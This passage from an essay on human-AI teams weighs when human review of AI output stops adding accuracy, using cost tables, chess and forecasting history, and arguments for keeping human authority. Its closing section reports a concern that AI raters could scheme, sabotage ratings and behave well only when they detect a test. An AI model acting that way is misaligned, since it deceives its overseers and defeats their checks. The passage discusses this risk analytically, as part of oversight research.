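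| Costs | Reviewers spoil 2% | Reviewers spoil 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Review free, all errors cost the same | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |
| Review $2, any error $100 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Review $2, missed error $10,000, spoiled answer $100 | 7.6 years | 8.5 years |

When each error costs $100, reviewing ten times as carefully extends the useful period by less than ten months, because most reviews find nothing and still cost $2. High stakes extend it much more, but with diminishing returns. Once a missed error is very expensive, making it ten times as expensive adds only about 3.3 years, the time the AI takes to cut its errors tenfold.

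Faster progress would shorten all of these times proportionally. If errors halved every six months, each duration in the table would be half as long.

The example also assumes that reviewers keep catching the same share of the AI's errors as it improves. On web-search questions, people corrected a smaller share of errors when the model was more accurate, though the samples were small. If the share that reviewers catch fell by a fifth each year, free review would stop helping after 1.6 years instead of 2.1, or after 4.0 years instead of 5.3. Practice could keep review useful for longer if it taught reviewers to spoil fewer right answers.

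Choosing what to review can make a bigger difference than either. Suppose the AI's error rate has fallen to 5%, and half of its errors are in the 10% of answers it is least confident about. The reviewers who spoil 2% of right answers would lower the overall error rate by only 0.1 points if they checked everything. If they checked only the low-confidence answers, they would lower it by 0.85 points with a tenth of the work. Human review can therefore stay useful past the break-even point for the average answer, as long as there is a way to pick out the answers worth checking.

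An AI could itself decide when to involve a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested whether language models do this at the right moments. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model decided whether to move its own or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction.

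Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. These models gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games when the person's figure was two steps closer to the target, and in at most 5% when it was equally far away or farther. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and did not involve the person more when the person was closer.

The study is small and purely descriptive, and all four participants were also authors of the paper. The person's advantage was also unusually simple. The models could see the whole maze and both figures, so they could work out who was closer, and they suggested a direction every time they gave away the first move. They used the person's position but hardly needed the person's judgement. Recognising that somebody knows better is much harder, and routers mostly failed at it on the general tasks. Even in the maze, the capable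 models missed about a fifth of their chances to use the person's shorter route.

### Predictions from chess, and how they have done

The best-known predictions about human-AI teams came from chess. Tyler Cowen and Garry Kasparov presented centaurs, teams of a human and a chess engine, as a model for the future of work. In December 2017, Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Cowen shares with Alex Tabarrok, published "The Age of the Centaur is *Over* Skynet Goes Live" (2017) after AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, beat the engine Stockfish. Because Stockfish played without a human partner, the result showed that engines still had room to improve but left open whether a person could add anything to one.

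A year later, in a Reddit discussion titled *AlphaZero*, the pseudonymous writer gwern called the optimism about centaurs irresponsible. Gwern argued that engines were always going to keep improving until the human became "a net liability", and that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go.

People often credit gwern with a stronger prediction, that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. Those words come from the headline that avturchin (2018) put above a quotation of gwern's comment on the forum LessWrong, in *Gwern about centaurs*. The comment does not include the ten-year limit.

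The ten-year limit is already wrong as a universal rule. Sixteen years passed between Kasparov's first advanced chess match in 1998 and the last recorded centaur lead in 2014, and for longer than that, correspondence players kept finding ideas that engines missed. Weather forecasters predicted heavy rain better than single models for about two decades, although by the end they were not clearly better than a blend of models.

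Hurricane forecasting is a less clear case. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in official track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Forecasters kept pace with the models throughout this improvement, and in 2023–2025 their track forecasts were about as accurate as the best automatic blends. Forecasters and models worked together for far more than ten years, though by the end of that period the forecasters added little to the average accuracy of track forecasts.

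The evidence for Go in gwern's comment is weaker than the wording suggests. It consists of how far programs had surpassed champions by 2017, and the comment cites no test of a champion working with a program. The estimate of a year could be right, but nobody measured it.

The ten-year limit may still hold for the AI systems people are starting to use now. The first controlled trials of doctors using GPT-4 took place in late 2023, so no pairing of a person with such a model can reach ten years before 2033. In the illustration above, with free review and equal costs, reviewers would last ten years only if they changed fewer than about one in 12,800 right answers to wrong ones. gwern also thought the chess era would have been shorter if more people had been seriously researching computer chess. AI now attracts enormous research effort, so the length of the chess era is probably a poor guide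 and may overestimate how long humans will remain useful.

A reader of avturchin's post objected that games with limited options and no hidden information do not represent the whole range of human work. gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either. That is a fair reply to them, but it does not support the prediction, because chess is then not evidence for either side.

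Evidence from outside games is more useful here. The atmosphere is an open system that forecasters never fully observe, yet they too lost their average lead over blends, so hidden information alone does not preserve people's advantage. But weather forecasts, like chess games, can all be scored. Developers can improve a system quickly when they have clear scores to train it on, so people may keep their advantage longer in work where nobody agrees on the score or where it arrives years later.

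*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay based mainly on ideas from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, predicts that fields will move from a human period to a "cyborg" period, when human-AI teams beat either alone, and then to an AI period, when human help is useless or harmful. Fields make these transitions at different times, and some might skip the cyborg period or never leave it. The essay put chess and Go in the AI period and programming in the cyborg period, and said supply chains had been in the cyborg period for decades.

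The varied dates in the table fit this account, but so would almost any dates, because the account sets no limit on how long a period lasts. A field may also be too large a unit. Hurricane forecasters, for example, lost their lead on some track forecasts but kept it on forecasts of rapid strengthening. The essay acknowledges that smaller units might be more useful.

A comment on the essay suggests a practical test based on the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. The best plan spends all of it on people in the human period and all of it on AI in the AI period. In between, the best plan includes some of each, even if the price of either changes tenfold. This test is stricter than asking whether a reviewer catches more errors than they introduce, because the same money could buy more computing time or a second AI reviewer. By this test, centaurs might have stopped being the best choice in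 chess before 2014, if a faster computer would have improved the engine as much as the person did.

### Reasons to keep people who no longer add accuracy

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to expect that people will still be needed once AI raters are better: AI may keep particular weaknesses, only people can settle what people value, and AI raters may not deserve trust.

The argument that people remain useful because AI still has weaknesses is also about accuracy, so the break-even condition still applies. The argument is more persuasive when someone is attacking the system, because an attacker who has found a weakness in the AI would also have to fool the person. Average accuracy on ordinary cases does not measure that protection. The ring attack in Go is a good example, although a program had to find it first.

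The argument from values has a firmer basis. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the authority on their own preferences, and that those preferences change. An AI might predict them well in familiar situations, but in completely new ones somebody would have to ask. However, this authority doesn't extend to other people's preferences, so a hired reviewer has no special claim to know what the user wants. Online recruits were worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at guessing which of two replies a user had preferred.

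The security expert Bruce Schneier's essay *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) draws a similar line between facts and values. On factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, he expects human-AI teams to do best for a period before AI alone surpasses them. He thinks people will probably keep deciding questions such as the right immigration policy, because these have no single correct answer. Machines could apply the rules people set and send the hard cases back to them.

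Many decisions require both a prediction and a value judgment. A bail judge has to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court and also decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. Most judges in the American study made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, but that doesn't justify letting the algorithm decide how to weigh a person's freedom against the risk. A court could let people set the acceptable risk and leave more of the prediction to the algorithm. It would still need a way to handle facts the algorithm didn't have, which seem to have helped the best tenth of judges.

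*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an AI agent may predict the results of a decision better than any engineer and still have no right to make it, because the project's owners answer for its costs and for their obligations to users. This case for human authority doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI. In the paper's view, the limits of that authority should stay the same as AI improves, but exercising it should take less work. Instead of reviewing every code change, people would review the decisions and requirements that software checks the changes against, which are fewer, shorter and more stable.

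The paper labels this as opinion, and measurements of accuracy cannot refute a claim about who has the right to decide. But they can show how much worse off owners and their users would be if owners often rejected an agent's better plan. Authority also means little if owners approve requirements they don't understand, so the proposal works only while those documents stay short and clear enough for owners to judge.

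Distrust of AI raters is the reason least affected by a good accuracy record. Jain and colleagues worry that more capable systems could scheme, secretly pursuing their own goals and sabotaging the ratings. If people examined 1,000 outputs and found no sabotage, the true rate in similar outputs could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the test would not catch an AI that behaved well because it had detected the test. People can scheme too, but Jain and colleagues note that institutions have long experience of guarding against it.

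This is a good reason to want a check that does not depend on the AI being honest, but it does not show that people can provide one. Weaker overseers had low success rates in three of the four games, which is discouraging. People may be more useful in roles other than judging individual outputs. Jain and colleagues suggest that even if AI raters did all the judging during training, people could still supply the examples that teach those raters, test their verdicts and write the rules they apply.
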